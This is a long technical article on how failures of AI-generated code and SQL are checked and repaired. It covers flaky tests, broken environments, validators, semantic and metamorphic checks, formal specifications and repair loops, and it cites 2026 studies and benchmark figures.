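An unstable test can pass on one run and fail on another, even when the code is the same. Brown and colleagues found inconsistent results in the test suites of 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Even the reference patches sometimes failed these suites. The researchers' overall results were similar when they left these problems out.

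For two problems, some patches gave stable results and others did not. Both problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference patches sort the items, but some of the models' patches do not, so those patches passed on some runs and failed on others. If users need the items in a fixed order, these patches have a real but intermittent bug; otherwise, the test is too strict.

Repeated runs can distinguish an intermittent failure from a consistent one. Suppose an unstable test rejects a correct patch on 20% of runs, and the runs are independent. The probability of three failures in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But an agent should not rerun a test just until it passes. If an incorrect patch has a 20% chance of passing on each run, it has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

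### Broken environments

Code can also fail because of the operating system, an outdated library, or a lack of memory or time. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that models scored significantly higher after the research organization made a major upgrade in February 2026 to how it runs the benchmark. The upgrade improved the environments, the software around the models and the token limits together, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the environments.

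*What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with a clearer cause. A small model failed a planning task in all five attempts, each time running past the 90-second limit. The software that ran the models had no limit on context length, so it reserved memory for the longest input each model could accept. One model with a 7.1 GB file took up 51 GB of memory on a computer with 64 GB. After the researchers limited the context length, the small model passed the task in all five attempts. In an ordinary log, its earlier failures had looked the same as those of a model that could not plan.

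### A validator that refused usable answers

Bozoğlan and colleagues found further faults in the software that checks an agent's work in LibreDB Studio, an open-source program for working with databases. The agent calls tools to inspect a database, run queries and submit its findings. A validator rejects any call that has the wrong fields or cites evidence that the agent did not collect. Over 8,199 runs, most of them with small open models, it rejected 14,008 calls. Of these, 69% were calls to the tool for submitting a report.

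In one case, a small model failed all five attempts at a data-analysis task, although it had reliably passed the five other kinds of task. It had to submit a report with one tool and present its answer with another. The answer needed a display format, such as a table, but the model put the format in the report. The validator rejected the answer because the format was missing and rejected the report with an instruction to remove the format, but its error messages didn't indicate that the format belonged with the answer. The model had produced everything the task required, but it failed because it had presented no answer.

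In another case, a model submitted a recommended SQL statement, a reason for it and the supporting evidence. It gave two of the fields the wrong names and sent the evidence as a single item instead of a one-item list. The validator reported that three fields were missing, and the model made the same mistake four times.

The model was partly at fault in both cases, because a correctly formatted call would have been accepted. But such a refusal does not show that the SQL or the analysis was wrong. The researchers could not see the cause for ten days, because the log recorded why the program had refused a call but not what the model had sent.

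They then made five changes to the software. For example, it now accepts an obvious misnaming of a field, and it explains where a misplaced field belongs. With the same models, prompts and tasks, all six models that they retested improved:

| Model | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|
| granite4.2:3b | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| mistral-nemo:12b | 18 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| llama3.1:8b | 10 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
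| cogito:8b | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| glm4 | 0 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| deepseek-r1:8b | 18 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

The repairs may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers retested tasks on which the models had done badly, so some scores would probably have risen by chance. The earlier scores of three models also combined runs from different days and settings. All of the researchers contribute to LibreDB Studio, although they published their data and a program that recalculates their figures.

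### An order of checks for a disputed failure

Someone who suspects a false failure should start with checks that take little effort and don't require judging what the user meant. An agent's claim that the test is wrong is a self-assessment, so it may be a reason to look but doesn't prove the test is wrong. A fair review also applies the same checks to some passes, because correcting only false failures can raise a score but never lower it.

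Suppose Query 3 has failed because the expected answer is 3.

1. Rerun the test a fixed number of times. If the result changes, either the test or the code is unstable. Query 3 returns 2 every time, so instability does not explain the failure.
2. Inspect the environment. Run the reference answer or other working code in the same setup, and read the log, including any submissions that a validator refused. In this case the orders table has loaded with all four rows, and the database runs both queries without an error.
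3. Compare the test with the request. Look for names, formats and features that the test requires but the request does not mention, and check that the reference answer fits the question. Here the question is about customers, but the reference query counts orders.
4. Seek an independent check. Ask someone who wrote neither the code nor the test to work out the answer in another way. Listing the March orders gives A, A and B, which is three orders from two customers.
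5. Ask the user. If the shop's owner wanted the number of orders, 3 is the right answer and the question needs rewording. If the owner wanted the number of customers, Query 3 is correct and the benchmark needs a new reference answer.

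## How can meaning be checked when the code already runs?

A text-to-SQL system in production has no reference query to compare its answers with, so nobody can measure its execution accuracy. Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, point out that developers can test a system before release but have no systematic way to notice if its accuracy falls afterward. Running the queries does not expose a mistake like Query 2's, because counting orders instead of customers still gives a plausible answer.

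A semantic check looks for this kind of mistake by comparing the code with what the user asked for. If a model makes the judgment by only reading the code, the check is still a self-assessment, even if it has many steps.

| Check | What decides the verdict | Does it catch Query 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | A model | Yes, if the model translates the query literally |
| Comparing features of the question and the query | A model | Probably, but the score may hide it |
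| Query plan check | A type checker | No |
| Database checks | The schema and the data | Only with a rule about repeated customers |
| Metamorphic test | Two runs of the query | Yes, with the right relation |
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Only if the specification counts customers |

### Back-translation

Back-translation turns a query into a question and compares it with the question the user asked. Sun and colleagues first give a model the schema and the SQL, and have it write the question that the SQL would answer. They then give the same model both questions and ask it, yes or no, whether they mean the same thing. The query's score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes".

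A literal translation of Query 2 is "How many orders did the shop receive in March?" This differs from "How many customers ordered in March?", so the query should get a low score. But the model might write "How many customers placed an order in March?", because the table has a customer column and people often ask about customers. That translation would correct the query's mistake, so the check would accept Query 2.

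The check also misses an ambiguity that the question and the query share. If the orders table covers several years, the condition `month = 3` includes orders from every March. The translated question still contains "in March", so it matches the original even if the user meant only March of this year.

Sun and colleagues tested back-translation in a loop of up to ten rounds. CodeLlama-7B, a small open model from 2023, wrote the code, and GPT-3.5-turbo judged it. In the baseline, GPT-3.5-turbo gave ordinary feedback on each attempt. The second version replaced this feedback with back-translation, and the third with the result of running the code. All three versions discarded code that didn't run, so even the baseline used some execution.

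| Version | Accuracy on Spider | Accuracy on BIRD | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.30% | 10.33% | 29% |
| Back-translation | 46.00% | 12.33% | 22% |
| Execution feedback | 46.50% | 15.00% | 41% |

GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems, and the model solves each one by writing a Python program. On these problems, back-translation lowered accuracy by 7 points, while execution feedback raised it by 12.

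Sun and colleagues suggest that back-translation compares overall meaning, which suits SQL, but does not check each step of a calculation. A SQL query usually has a clause for each part of the question, so it is fairly easy to turn back into a similar question. A program for a word problem may contain little more than arithmetic. Suppose a baker makes three trays of 12 rolls, burns five rolls and sells the rest at $2 each. The program `(3 * 12 - 5) * 2` is right, but it fits many other stories, and a translation with a different story would get a low score. If the variable names reveal the story, the model can restate the original question even when the program omits the burnt rolls. The loop stopped once a score exceeded 0.99, so a wrong program whose translation closely matched the question could have ended the search early.

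Comparing the two questions was probably not the weak step. GPT-3.5-turbo judged 93.5% of 600 test pairs correctly, including pairs that differed only in a detail such as "ascending" or "descending". Sun and colleagues conclude that future work should improve the translation instead. But they built the test pairs from Spider, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model compares word problems.

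The accuracy figures for SQL are weak evidence. Sun and colleagues report sampling 400 questions each from Spider and BIRD, and give no confidence intervals. On Spider, back-translation gained about seven questions over the baseline and execution feedback about nine, but each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, or 20 questions. Some of the percentages also don't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 400. The baseline's 44.30% on Spider may be a rounded 44.25%, or 177 questions. The three BIRD figures would fit 31, 37 and 45 questions out of 300, so that sample may have been smaller than stated. The differences on GSM8K, with 500 questions, are too large to come from the choice of questions.

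Back-translation also cut the time for the Spider experiment from 29 hours to 13.5, while execution feedback cut it to 18.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to better revisions, which needed fewer rounds. But the experiment doesn't show how much either check would help a current model. A generator that gets 10% to 15% of BIRD questions right makes many obvious mistakes, while a stronger one makes fewer and subtler mistakes, which a translation may well hide.

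### Comparing features of the question and the query

In Arif and Singh's system, STEF, a language model lists the outputs, calculations, filters and groupings that the question requires, lists those in the SQL, and compares the two lists. For Query 2, the question requires a count of distinct customers, but the SQL counts rows. A developer can see from the lists where the two differ, which is more useful than being told only that they don't match.

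The model then gives a verdict and its confidence in that verdict, and STEF combines them with the result for the filters:

score = 10 × (filter points + verdict points) × confidence multiplier

A query gets 5 filter points if it applies every condition in the question. It gets 5 verdict points for "Correct", 3 for "Likely Correct", 2 for "Potentially Incorrect" and 0 for "Incorrect". The multiplier is 1 if the model's confidence is at least 0.85, 0.8 if it is at least 0.65, and 0.5 otherwise.

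Query 2 has the right filter, `month = 3`, so it would still score 50 out of 100 if the model confidently judged it "Incorrect". STEF classes that score as "marginal" and sends the query to a person for review. If the model missed the difference and answered "Likely Correct", Query 2 would score 80, which counts as "good".

STEF doesn't use the schema, so it instructs the model to assume that every table and column exists. Query 1 counts distinct values of `client_id`, which appears to answer the question exactly, so it could score 100 even though the database would reject it.

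In production, three systems had mean scores of 82.1, 87.4 and 91.3. Arif and Singh used developers' judgments to set the confidence thresholds but don't report how often STEF agreed with those judgments, so we can't read a mean score of 87.4 as 87.4% accuracy.

### Checkable query plans

A query plan lists the operations of a query one at a time, such as reading a table, keeping certain rows and counting them. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VeriPIE*, have a model write plans in a small language called QuerySketch instead of writing SQL directly. A checker in Lean, a theorem prover and programming language, then processes each plan:

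1. It parses the text of the plan.
2. It looks up every table and column in the schema, and checks the types, the grouping and the form of the output.
3. If the plan passes, the software translates it into SQL. If the plan fails, the model receives a diagnosis and may revise it.

The verdict in the second step comes from outside the model. A plan for Query 1 would fail because the schema has no `client_id`. A plan for Query 2 would pass because counting the March rows is a valid operation. But each step of a plan names the columns it passes on, so a reviewer might notice that the plan for Query 2 is supposed to count customers without using `customer_id`.

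Jha and colleagues state that an accepted plan may not answer the question. They also have no proof that the translation into SQL preserves all of the plan's meaning.

Their system, VeriPIE, therefore looks for disagreement as well. It produces 16 candidate queries for each question, half of them from plans, and groups those that return the same result. It then searches small databases for one on which candidates in the same group give different results. Their example is a request for accounts with no matching payment. One query uses `NOT IN` and another uses `NOT EXISTS`, and both give the same answer as long as every payment has an account number. If a payment has no account number, SQL treats the comparison between that payment and any account as unknown. The `NOT IN` query may then drop accounts that it should return, while the `NOT EXISTS` query still returns them.

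For the March question, this search, like SpotIt's, could separate Query 2 from Query 3 but not show which one the user wanted. VeriPIE mainly favors the largest group, so it may still choose the wrong answer if the model writes `COUNT(*)` more often than `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)`. Jha and colleagues suggest showing a user the database that separates the queries and letting them choose between the two results. They have not tested this, but it seems promising because a shop owner who cannot read SQL can still say whether a customer with two orders counts once or twice.

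GPT-5.6 Luna's results on Spider's 1,034 development questions, each scored on several databases, roughly indicate how much each part contributes.

| Version | Correct first answers |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.05% |
| Without repair of failed plans | 71.76% |
| Choosing by execution results, without structural or bounded checks | 71.28% |
| Only queries written through plans | 71.18% |
| Only queries written directly as SQL | 68.37% |

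Repairing failed plans led to three more correct answers, and the structural checks and the search for separating databases together led to eight more. Writing plans instead of SQL added 29, but some of that gain may come from the model working in smaller steps and not from the checker. DIN-SQL, an older method without these checks, got 71.86% with the same model and took 12 seconds per question instead of 40. On BIRD, VeriPIE scored 68.90%, only 0.45 points above DeepEye, the system it builds on. All of these figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

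The gains were bigger when the system could return two queries. One of VeriPIE's two queries was correct for 78.43% of the Spider questions, compared with 74.66% for two attempts by DIN-SQL. Returning two queries helps only if someone can tell which is correct.

### Checks against the database

A plan check relies on the schema, but the data can also contradict a query. Some simple checks need no reference answer:

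- **Types.** The `month` column holds numbers, so a comparison with the text "March" is suspicious even if the database allows it.
- **Keys.** A primary key identifies each row uniquely. In the orders table, `id` is a key and `customer_id` is not, so a count of rows may include the same customer more than once.
- **Row counts.** Joining orders to a table of purchased items would repeat each order once per item. A sudden rise in the number of rows can expose this, as it did for the French playing cards in BIRD.
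- **Value ranges.** A share of customers above 100% must be wrong.

Query 2 passes the checks on types and ranges, but the check on keys could flag it because the March rows contain three orders from only two customers. Klopfenstein and colleagues trace the two hospital counts described earlier to the same cause, a patient number that is not a key in the table of examinations. The check on keys only shows that counting rows and counting people give different answers. Somebody still has to read the question to decide which count is right.

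*SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that needs several checks. One BIRD question is how many of the clients who opened accounts at the Jesenik branch were women. The generated query returned 0, while the reference query returned 26. The generated query's filters matched nothing because they used "jesenik" with a lowercase j and "Female" where the database has "F". The query also joined client numbers to account numbers, which do not correspond. Correcting only the filters would have given 23, which is wrong but plausible. Checking the join against the schema would still have exposed the error, because the schema has no direct link between the two tables.

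Gong and colleagues measured how reliable such warnings are. The table covers queries that two text-to-SQL systems, both using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote for the BIRD benchmark. Precision is the share of flagged queries that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong queries that the check flagged.

| Check | Precision, MAC-SQL | Recall, MAC-SQL | Precision, CHESS | Recall, CHESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
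| Abnormal result | 100% | 6.7% | 98.5% | 13.3% |
| Filter that matches nothing | 75.8% | 7.8% | 81.3% | 10.6% |
| Join on the wrong columns | 92.9% | 2.2% | 100% | 0.4% |
| More tables joined than necessary | 62.2% | 10.2% | 55.1% | 8.8% |
| Model's check of its own query | 65.3% | 7.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |

A flag from the first check in the table is strong evidence that a query is wrong, but passing the check is almost no evidence that it is correct. For CHESS, the check flagged 65 wrong queries and one correct one. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that a query was wrong by more than 100, although the exact factor is uncertain with only one false alarm. Passing multiplied the odds that a query was correct by only about 1.15, because most wrong queries return nothing unusual. The model's own check flagged 77 wrong queries and 76 correct ones, and a flag from it multiplied the odds of an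 error by about 2.

Combining all the database and model checks found more errors but also raised more false alarms. For CHESS, the combination flagged 44.7% of the wrong queries, but only 52.5% of its flags were right. Asking the model directly whether the query was correct had about the same precision and found only 15.7% of the errors. Gong and colleagues used BIRD's reference queries to decide which queries were wrong, so the faults that Jin and Zhu found in BIRD probably affect all these figures.

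### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test runs the code twice and checks a relation that must hold between the two results. For example, a function that squares numbers must return the same result for 7 and −7. We can check this without knowing that the result should be 49, and the same relation holds for any other number and its negative. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed the method in 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026).

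For the March question, a second March order from the same customer must not change the answer. If we add the row (5, B, 3) to the orders table, Query 3 returns 2 before and after, but Query 2 goes from 3 to 4 and so fails. The test doesn't require an expected answer. It also detects the error on the shortened table, where Query 2 happens to give the right answer, because adding customer A's second order changes Query 2's result from 2 to 3.

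A single relation can miss many mistakes. The next table adds two relations and two wrong queries, `SELECT 2` and a version of Query 3 without the month condition.

| Added row | Correct behaviour | Query 2 | Query 3 | `SELECT 2` | No month condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March order from customer B | No change | 3 → 4, fails | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 |
| March order from new customer D | Rises by 1 | 3 → 4 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2, fails | 3 → 4 |
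| April order from new customer D | No change | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 4, fails |

Each wrong query fails exactly one of the tests. A query that always added 1 to the correct answer would pass all three, because these relations constrain only how the answer changes, not its starting value.

Running the code shows whether a relation holds, but someone has to choose the relation based on their understanding of the question. If the shop's owner really wanted the number of orders, the right query would violate the first relation. A model can also propose relations, but if it has misread the question, its relations may fit the misreading.

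A tester can also change the question or the schema instead of the data. *MT-Teql* (2020) describes four changes to the question, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and eight to the schema, such as shuffling or renaming columns. None of them should alter the logic of the query a model writes. A later method, MRSQLGen, compares the results of running the original and transformed queries, according to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026).

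If the result changes when the question is reworded, the model is inconsistent, but the change doesn't show which query is wrong. A model may also confuse customers with orders for every wording of the question, and then all of its queries agree even though they are wrong. The test can also raise false alarms, because two phrasings that look equivalent may not be. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) manually reviewed 937 violations and found that only about 60% were real faults. Those tests concerned language tasks, where it is hard to change a text without changing its meaning. Relations like the three in the table are exact once we know what the question means.

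### What a formal proof adds

The runs described so far use particular data, whereas a formal proof covers every permitted input. The programmer writes a specification with preconditions, which define the inputs the program must handle, and postconditions, which define what must be true of its output. A proof checker then confirms that each step of the proof follows. If the checker is sound, a program with an accepted proof meets its specification.

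For the March question, suppose the postcondition is that the result equals the number of rows with `month = 3`. Query 2 meets it for every possible orders table, and a valid proof of this would remove any doubt about untested data. But the query still counts orders, and the user needs a proof that the result equals the number of different customers in those rows. No such proof is possible for Query 2.

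A specification can also be too weak to exclude wrong programs. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. The tool shows that a specification is weak by finding a second program that also provably meets it, along with an input on which the two programs return different results.

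In one example, a program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the result is not negative. If the lowest rung is at height 463 and the longest possible step is 1, the original program correctly returns 462. A program that always returns 0 also meets the specification, and the verifier built into the programming language Dafny accepts both.

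The specification for the ladder came from VeriEquivBench, a benchmark that used a language model to write one strong and one weak specification for each problem. In the files with a single program, 70.2% of the specifications labelled as strong turned out to be weak. People also make this mistake, but less often. Silva and colleagues disagreed with the human labels in another benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, for 20 of 218 programs, and 19 of those had weak specifications labelled as strong. Their study covers only programs that Dafny could already verify, so the rates may differ for others.

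A weak specification is sometimes appropriate. If the user wants any one of several equally short routes, the specification should allow all of them. A strong specification can still be wrong. Requiring the result to equal the number of March rows is strong because it allows exactly one answer for each table, but it describes the wrong question.

Mature verified systems have had similar gaps. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system. Its code handled each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the faulty system still passed verification.

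### Can models write the specification?

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, measured specification writing separately from coding and proving. Their benchmark has 1,006 competition problems in the programming language Rust. For each task, a model had one attempt at each problem, and GPT-5.5 had the best overall results:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code from the description | 97.51% | 95.43% |
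| Write the specification from the description | 57.16% | 27.24% |
| Prove given code against a given specification | 13.82% | 12.52% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.76% | 3.58% |

Both models wrote programs that passed the tests far more often than they wrote correct formal specifications. If the same model writes both a program and its specification, the specification may well be the less reliable of the two, so a proof that they agree is weaker evidence that the program is correct.

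Xie and colleagues had to use tests to grade most of the specifications. They used proofs to compare preconditions with the reference version, but found that current models could not reliably do the same for postconditions. Instead, they turned each postcondition into a program that accepts or rejects an output, then tested whether it accepted correct outputs and rejected deliberately wrong ones, with a median of 2,610 wrong outputs per problem. So even when a proof shows that a program meets its specification in every case, the specification may still be wrong in cases that were not tested.

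The same tests found 60 faulty postconditions in the benchmark itself, which human experts had already reviewed. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted −9 and −8.

Proving has improved much faster than these figures from May 2026 suggest. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for an edition of the benchmark with 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The model could submit each proof up to 40 times and test drafts in between, so the result is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's single attempts. The team also used its own company's verifier. With the benchmark's original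 verifier and up to ten attempts, Opus 5.5 proved 49 of a sample of 50 problems, 18 of them on the first attempt. The original proofs were public before the model's release, so some of them may have been in its training data.

In both experiments, Opus 5.5 started from specifications that people had already reviewed. This is common in research on verified code. *P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks, and only two, Verina and Clever, ask the model to write the specification. The other six supply it, and three of those also supply the code. High scores on these six therefore measure how well a model can meet a formal requirement. They don't test the step where Query 2 went wrong, working out what the user wanted to count. Serbanuta and colleagues also leave open how far their results carry over to their customers' software, for which somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

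## How does a runtime result trigger a repair?

When a check rejects a program or query, a repair loop sends the runtime result back to the model, asks for a revision and runs the checks again. This works best when the result identifies a specific mistake, such as a column that does not exist. The loop cannot repair a mistake that no check detects, and it can break code that was already correct.

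### The repair loop

A typical loop has seven steps:

1. Run the code in isolation, for example in a separate process or on a copy of the database, with a time limit. A faulty program then can't delete real data or run forever.
2. Classify the outcome as a pass, an error, a timeout or a wrong result. If every check passes, go to step 7. If the environment or the checker caused a failure, repair that and leave the code alone.
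3. Choose the feedback, such as the error message or the input that produced a wrong result.
4. Ask the model for a revision, and give it the original request, the current code and the feedback.
5. Run every check again, including those that the previous version passed.
6. Keep the best version so far, for example the one that passes the most checks.
7. Stop if every check passes or the budget runs out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

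*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) describes a simple repair loop for small models. It runs each program with the benchmark's tests in a separate process, with a ten-second time limit. If the program fails, a model receives the problem, the code and the traceback, which is Python's report of the error and where it occurred. Each repair starts from the latest program instead of the best one so far.

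Steps 5 and 6 matter because a revision can replace one mistake with another. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) describes a HumanEval problem on which Llama 4 Maverick's five attempts produced, in order, a wrong answer, an undefined name error, two more wrong answers and a timeout. A loop that returned the last version would have given the user the program that timed out.

### Tracing the orders example

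Suppose a model answers the March question with Query 1, which counts distinct values of `client_id`. The loop runs the query on a copy of the orders table, and the database reports that this column does not exist. The model receives the query, the error message and the table's column names (`id`, `customer_id` and `month`). It replaces `client_id` with `customer_id`, which gives Query 3. The new query returns 2, and the loop stops.

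The same message could also have led to Query 2. Replacing `COUNT(DISTINCT client_id)` with `COUNT(*)` also removes the reference to the missing column, so the loop would stop with the wrong answer, 3.

If the model writes Query 2 first, the loop never triggers a revision, because the query runs and its result looks plausible. A revision starts only if a semantic check fails, such as the metamorphic test that adds another March order from customer B. That failure also gives the model a clue about the mistake.

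Mistakes like Query 2's are common. In *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair*, Vo, Chu and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write one query for each development question in Spider and BIRD. The model got 425 Spider questions and 945 BIRD questions wrong. About 85% of the wrong Spider queries and 58% of the wrong BIRD queries ran without an error. A loop that reacts only to database errors would have left the wrong queries that ran unchanged.

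### What to feed back

The table shows feedback that a loop could give about Query 2 if it knew the expected answer.

| Feedback | Example for Query 2 | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare failure | The query is wrong. | What is wrong and how to fix it |
| Compiler or database message | None, because the query runs. | What is wrong and how to fix it |
| Failing input with expected and actual output | On the orders table, the result should be 2 but is 3. | Why the result is too high |
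| Trace | The month condition keeps rows 1, 2 and 3, and the query counts three rows. | That rows 1 and 2 belong to the same customer |
| Suspect line | The mistake is probably in `COUNT(*)`. | What to count instead |

The trace and outputs record what happened during a run, but a tool or model usually guesses which line is at fault, and that guess can be wrong.

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the kind of feedback affects code repair. It used one faulty piece of Python code for each of 572 tasks from HumanEval, SWE-bench Verified and CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from real projects. Some of the faults were real, and the researchers introduced the others. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each had one chance to repair each piece of code with each kind of feedback.

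| Feedback | Average repair success |
|---|---|
| Mixed: test results, static analysis, a bare failure message and an expert hint | 63.6% |
| Expert hint from a model that had seen the correct solution | 62.9% |
| Test results | 57.9% |
| Bare failure message | 53.1% |
| "Compiler" feedback from static analysis | 49.2% |
| Review by a model that had not seen the solution | 48.8% |

Giving the model test results raised the success rate by 4.8 points compared with only telling it that the code was wrong. The two highest rates are less relevant to everyday use because they depended on having the correct solution, and someone who already has it doesn't need a repair.

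The "compiler" feedback came from tools such as pylint, which look for errors and poor style without running the code, so its low rate does not mean that error messages are useless. In one example, a function passed too many arguments to a helper function. The traceback from a failed test showed the mismatch, and the model removed the extra argument. The static analysis reported unused arguments instead, and the model left the faulty call in place.

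As feedback, a review by a model that hadn't seen the solution was 4.3 points worse than the bare failure message. A review can misdiagnose the fault and lead the repairing model away from it, whereas a bare failure message leaves the model to find the fault on its own. The reviews may have been poor partly because they came from a fairly weak model, GPT-4o-mini. On the SWE-bench tasks, the reviews and the bare message worked about equally well.

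The instructions that come with the feedback also affect how much a repair helps. Arimbur compared a prompt that asked only for a corrected function with one that asked the model to work through the error, its cause and the fix. Over two rounds of repair on HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B gained 6.7 points with the simple prompt and 12.2 with the longer one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 9.8 and 11.6 points. Some of the difference may be chance, since the 70B model's score before any repair varied by 3 points between runs.

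### Why outside evidence helps

In 2023 Xinyun Chen and colleagues introduced Self-Debugging, in which a model uses execution results to find and fix mistakes in its own code. According to Arimbur, they tried feedback including simple error messages, code explanations and unit-test traces. The same year, Jie Huang and colleagues warned in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models cannot reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Vo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that trying to do so can make the reasoning worse.

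*Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in code. Four open models from 2023 and 2024 together wrote 356 C programs for 89 simple tasks, and 201 passed their tests. The researchers then asked each model which of the programs were correct. Gemma 7B approved almost all of them, and Llama 3 8B rejected almost all. Llama 3 70B did best and was right about 65% of the time, but approving every program would have been right 56% of the time.

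Llama 3 70B was much more useful once it was told that a program had failed. It repaired 59% of the 155 failing programs when given one failed test at a time, for up to six rounds. Some of the repaired programs may still be wrong on other inputs, because each task had at most three tests and the model was given the ones its code failed.

The results for security faults followed the same pattern. When asked about each type of vulnerability, Llama 3 70B found only 5 of the 25 cases that Infer, a static analysis tool, had reported. When the models received Infer's reports, their repair rate reached 89%. Infer doesn't run the code, so this benefit came from outside evidence other than execution results.

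*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation*, an August 2026 preprint, compares one round of Self-Debug, which repairs code using execution feedback, with one round of Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and revises its own work. Both methods start from the same program, so luck in the first attempt cannot favor either of them. The preprint covers 21 combinations of seven models and three Python benchmarks.

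Self-Debug raised accuracy in 16 combinations, by up to 9.57 percentage points, and left it unchanged in the other five. Self-Refine lowered accuracy in 16 combinations, by up to 8.07 points, and raised it in four. It often broke correct programs more frequently than it fixed incorrect ones, and it used more tokens. Self-Debug rarely broke a correct program, but it helped only when the model acted on the reported failure and revised the program correctly.

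### Which errors models can repair

In McAndrews's experiments, up to three rounds of repair raised Llama 3.2 3B's average score over five runs from 46.7% to 57.3% on HumanEval and from 59.9% to 67.0% on MBPP. The loop used the benchmark's own tests, so its pass or fail results matched the benchmark's scoring exactly. A user with fewer or weaker tests would probably gain less.

The choice of model mattered more than the repair loop. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, which is similar in size to Llama 3.2 3B but specializes in code, solved 81.5% of HumanEval without any repair. The model that made the repairs seemed to matter more than the one that wrote the first draft. When a general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the programs and Llama 3.2 3B repaired them, the pair solved 57.1%, about the same as Llama 3.2 3B alone.

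Arimbur tested seven larger models from 2024 and 2025, allowing up to four repairs after the first attempt. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, possibly in part because of how its answers were formatted. They included long passages of reasoning that sometimes prevented the software from extracting the code, which may have caused some of its first attempts to fail.

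In both studies, the type of error strongly affected the chance of a repair on HumanEval. The ranges for the small models cover the setups McAndrews tried.

| Error | Small models (McAndrews) | Larger models (Arimbur) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | 50–67% | about 77% |
| Invalid syntax | 100%, from very few cases | about 66% |
| Wrong output (assertion error) | 4–24% | about 45% |

An undefined-name error gives the name and the line, but an assertion error may show only that the program returned 3 instead of 5, so the model has to find the cause itself. On MBPP, the larger models repaired about 63% of assertion errors, perhaps because the problems are shorter and the mistakes are easier to find.

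These rates reflect the kind of error as well as the value of the message. An undefined name is often a slip, whereas a wrong output may mean that the model misunderstood the task. The comparison by Dai and colleagues is better evidence of the message's value because it varied the feedback and kept the faulty code the same.

Even a precise error message can fail to produce a repair. McAndrews found two HumanEval problems on which every model kept using the same nonexistent name, although the traceback identified it each time. But wrong outputs are a bigger limitation, since they were the most common kind of failure for all seven models in Arimbur's study.

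### Repairs that break correct code

The experiment by Dai and colleagues started only from faulty code, so no repair could make a correct program wrong. In practice, nobody knows in advance which programs are faulty. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, build this uncertainty into their problem setting for text-to-SQL. A corrector receives a question, a database and a query that may already be right, and it never sees the reference query. They measure the change in execution accuracy as:

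ΔEX = (N_fix − N_reg) / M

Here N_fix is the number of wrong queries the corrector repairs, N_reg is the number of correct queries it breaks (regressions), and M is the total number of queries.

One study tested five correctors on 1,785 queries from three text-to-SQL systems, of which 1,130 were correct and 655 were wrong. Most of the queries came from a version of BIRD Mini-Dev with corrected reference answers.

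| Corrector | Wrong queries repaired | Correct queries broken | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 261 | 18 | 96% |
| MAGIC | 247 | 80 | 84% |
| SHARE | 228 | 117 | 77% |
| SQLFixAgent | 114 | 62 | 76% |
| TK-Boost | 239 | 178 | 70% |

The last column follows from the other two. Suppose a share p of the original queries is correct, and a corrector repairs a share f of the wrong queries and breaks a share b of the correct ones. It raises accuracy only if (1 − p)f is greater than pb, which means:

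p < f / (f + b)

TK-Boost repaired 36.5% of the wrong queries and broke 15.8% of the correct ones, so we would expect it to do more harm than good when more than about 70% of the original queries are correct. This happened on BIRD with DeepEye-SQL, the most accurate of the three systems, whose accuracy fell from 80.05% to 76.82%. A corrector that helps a current system may therefore harm a later, more accurate one unless it also breaks fewer correct queries.

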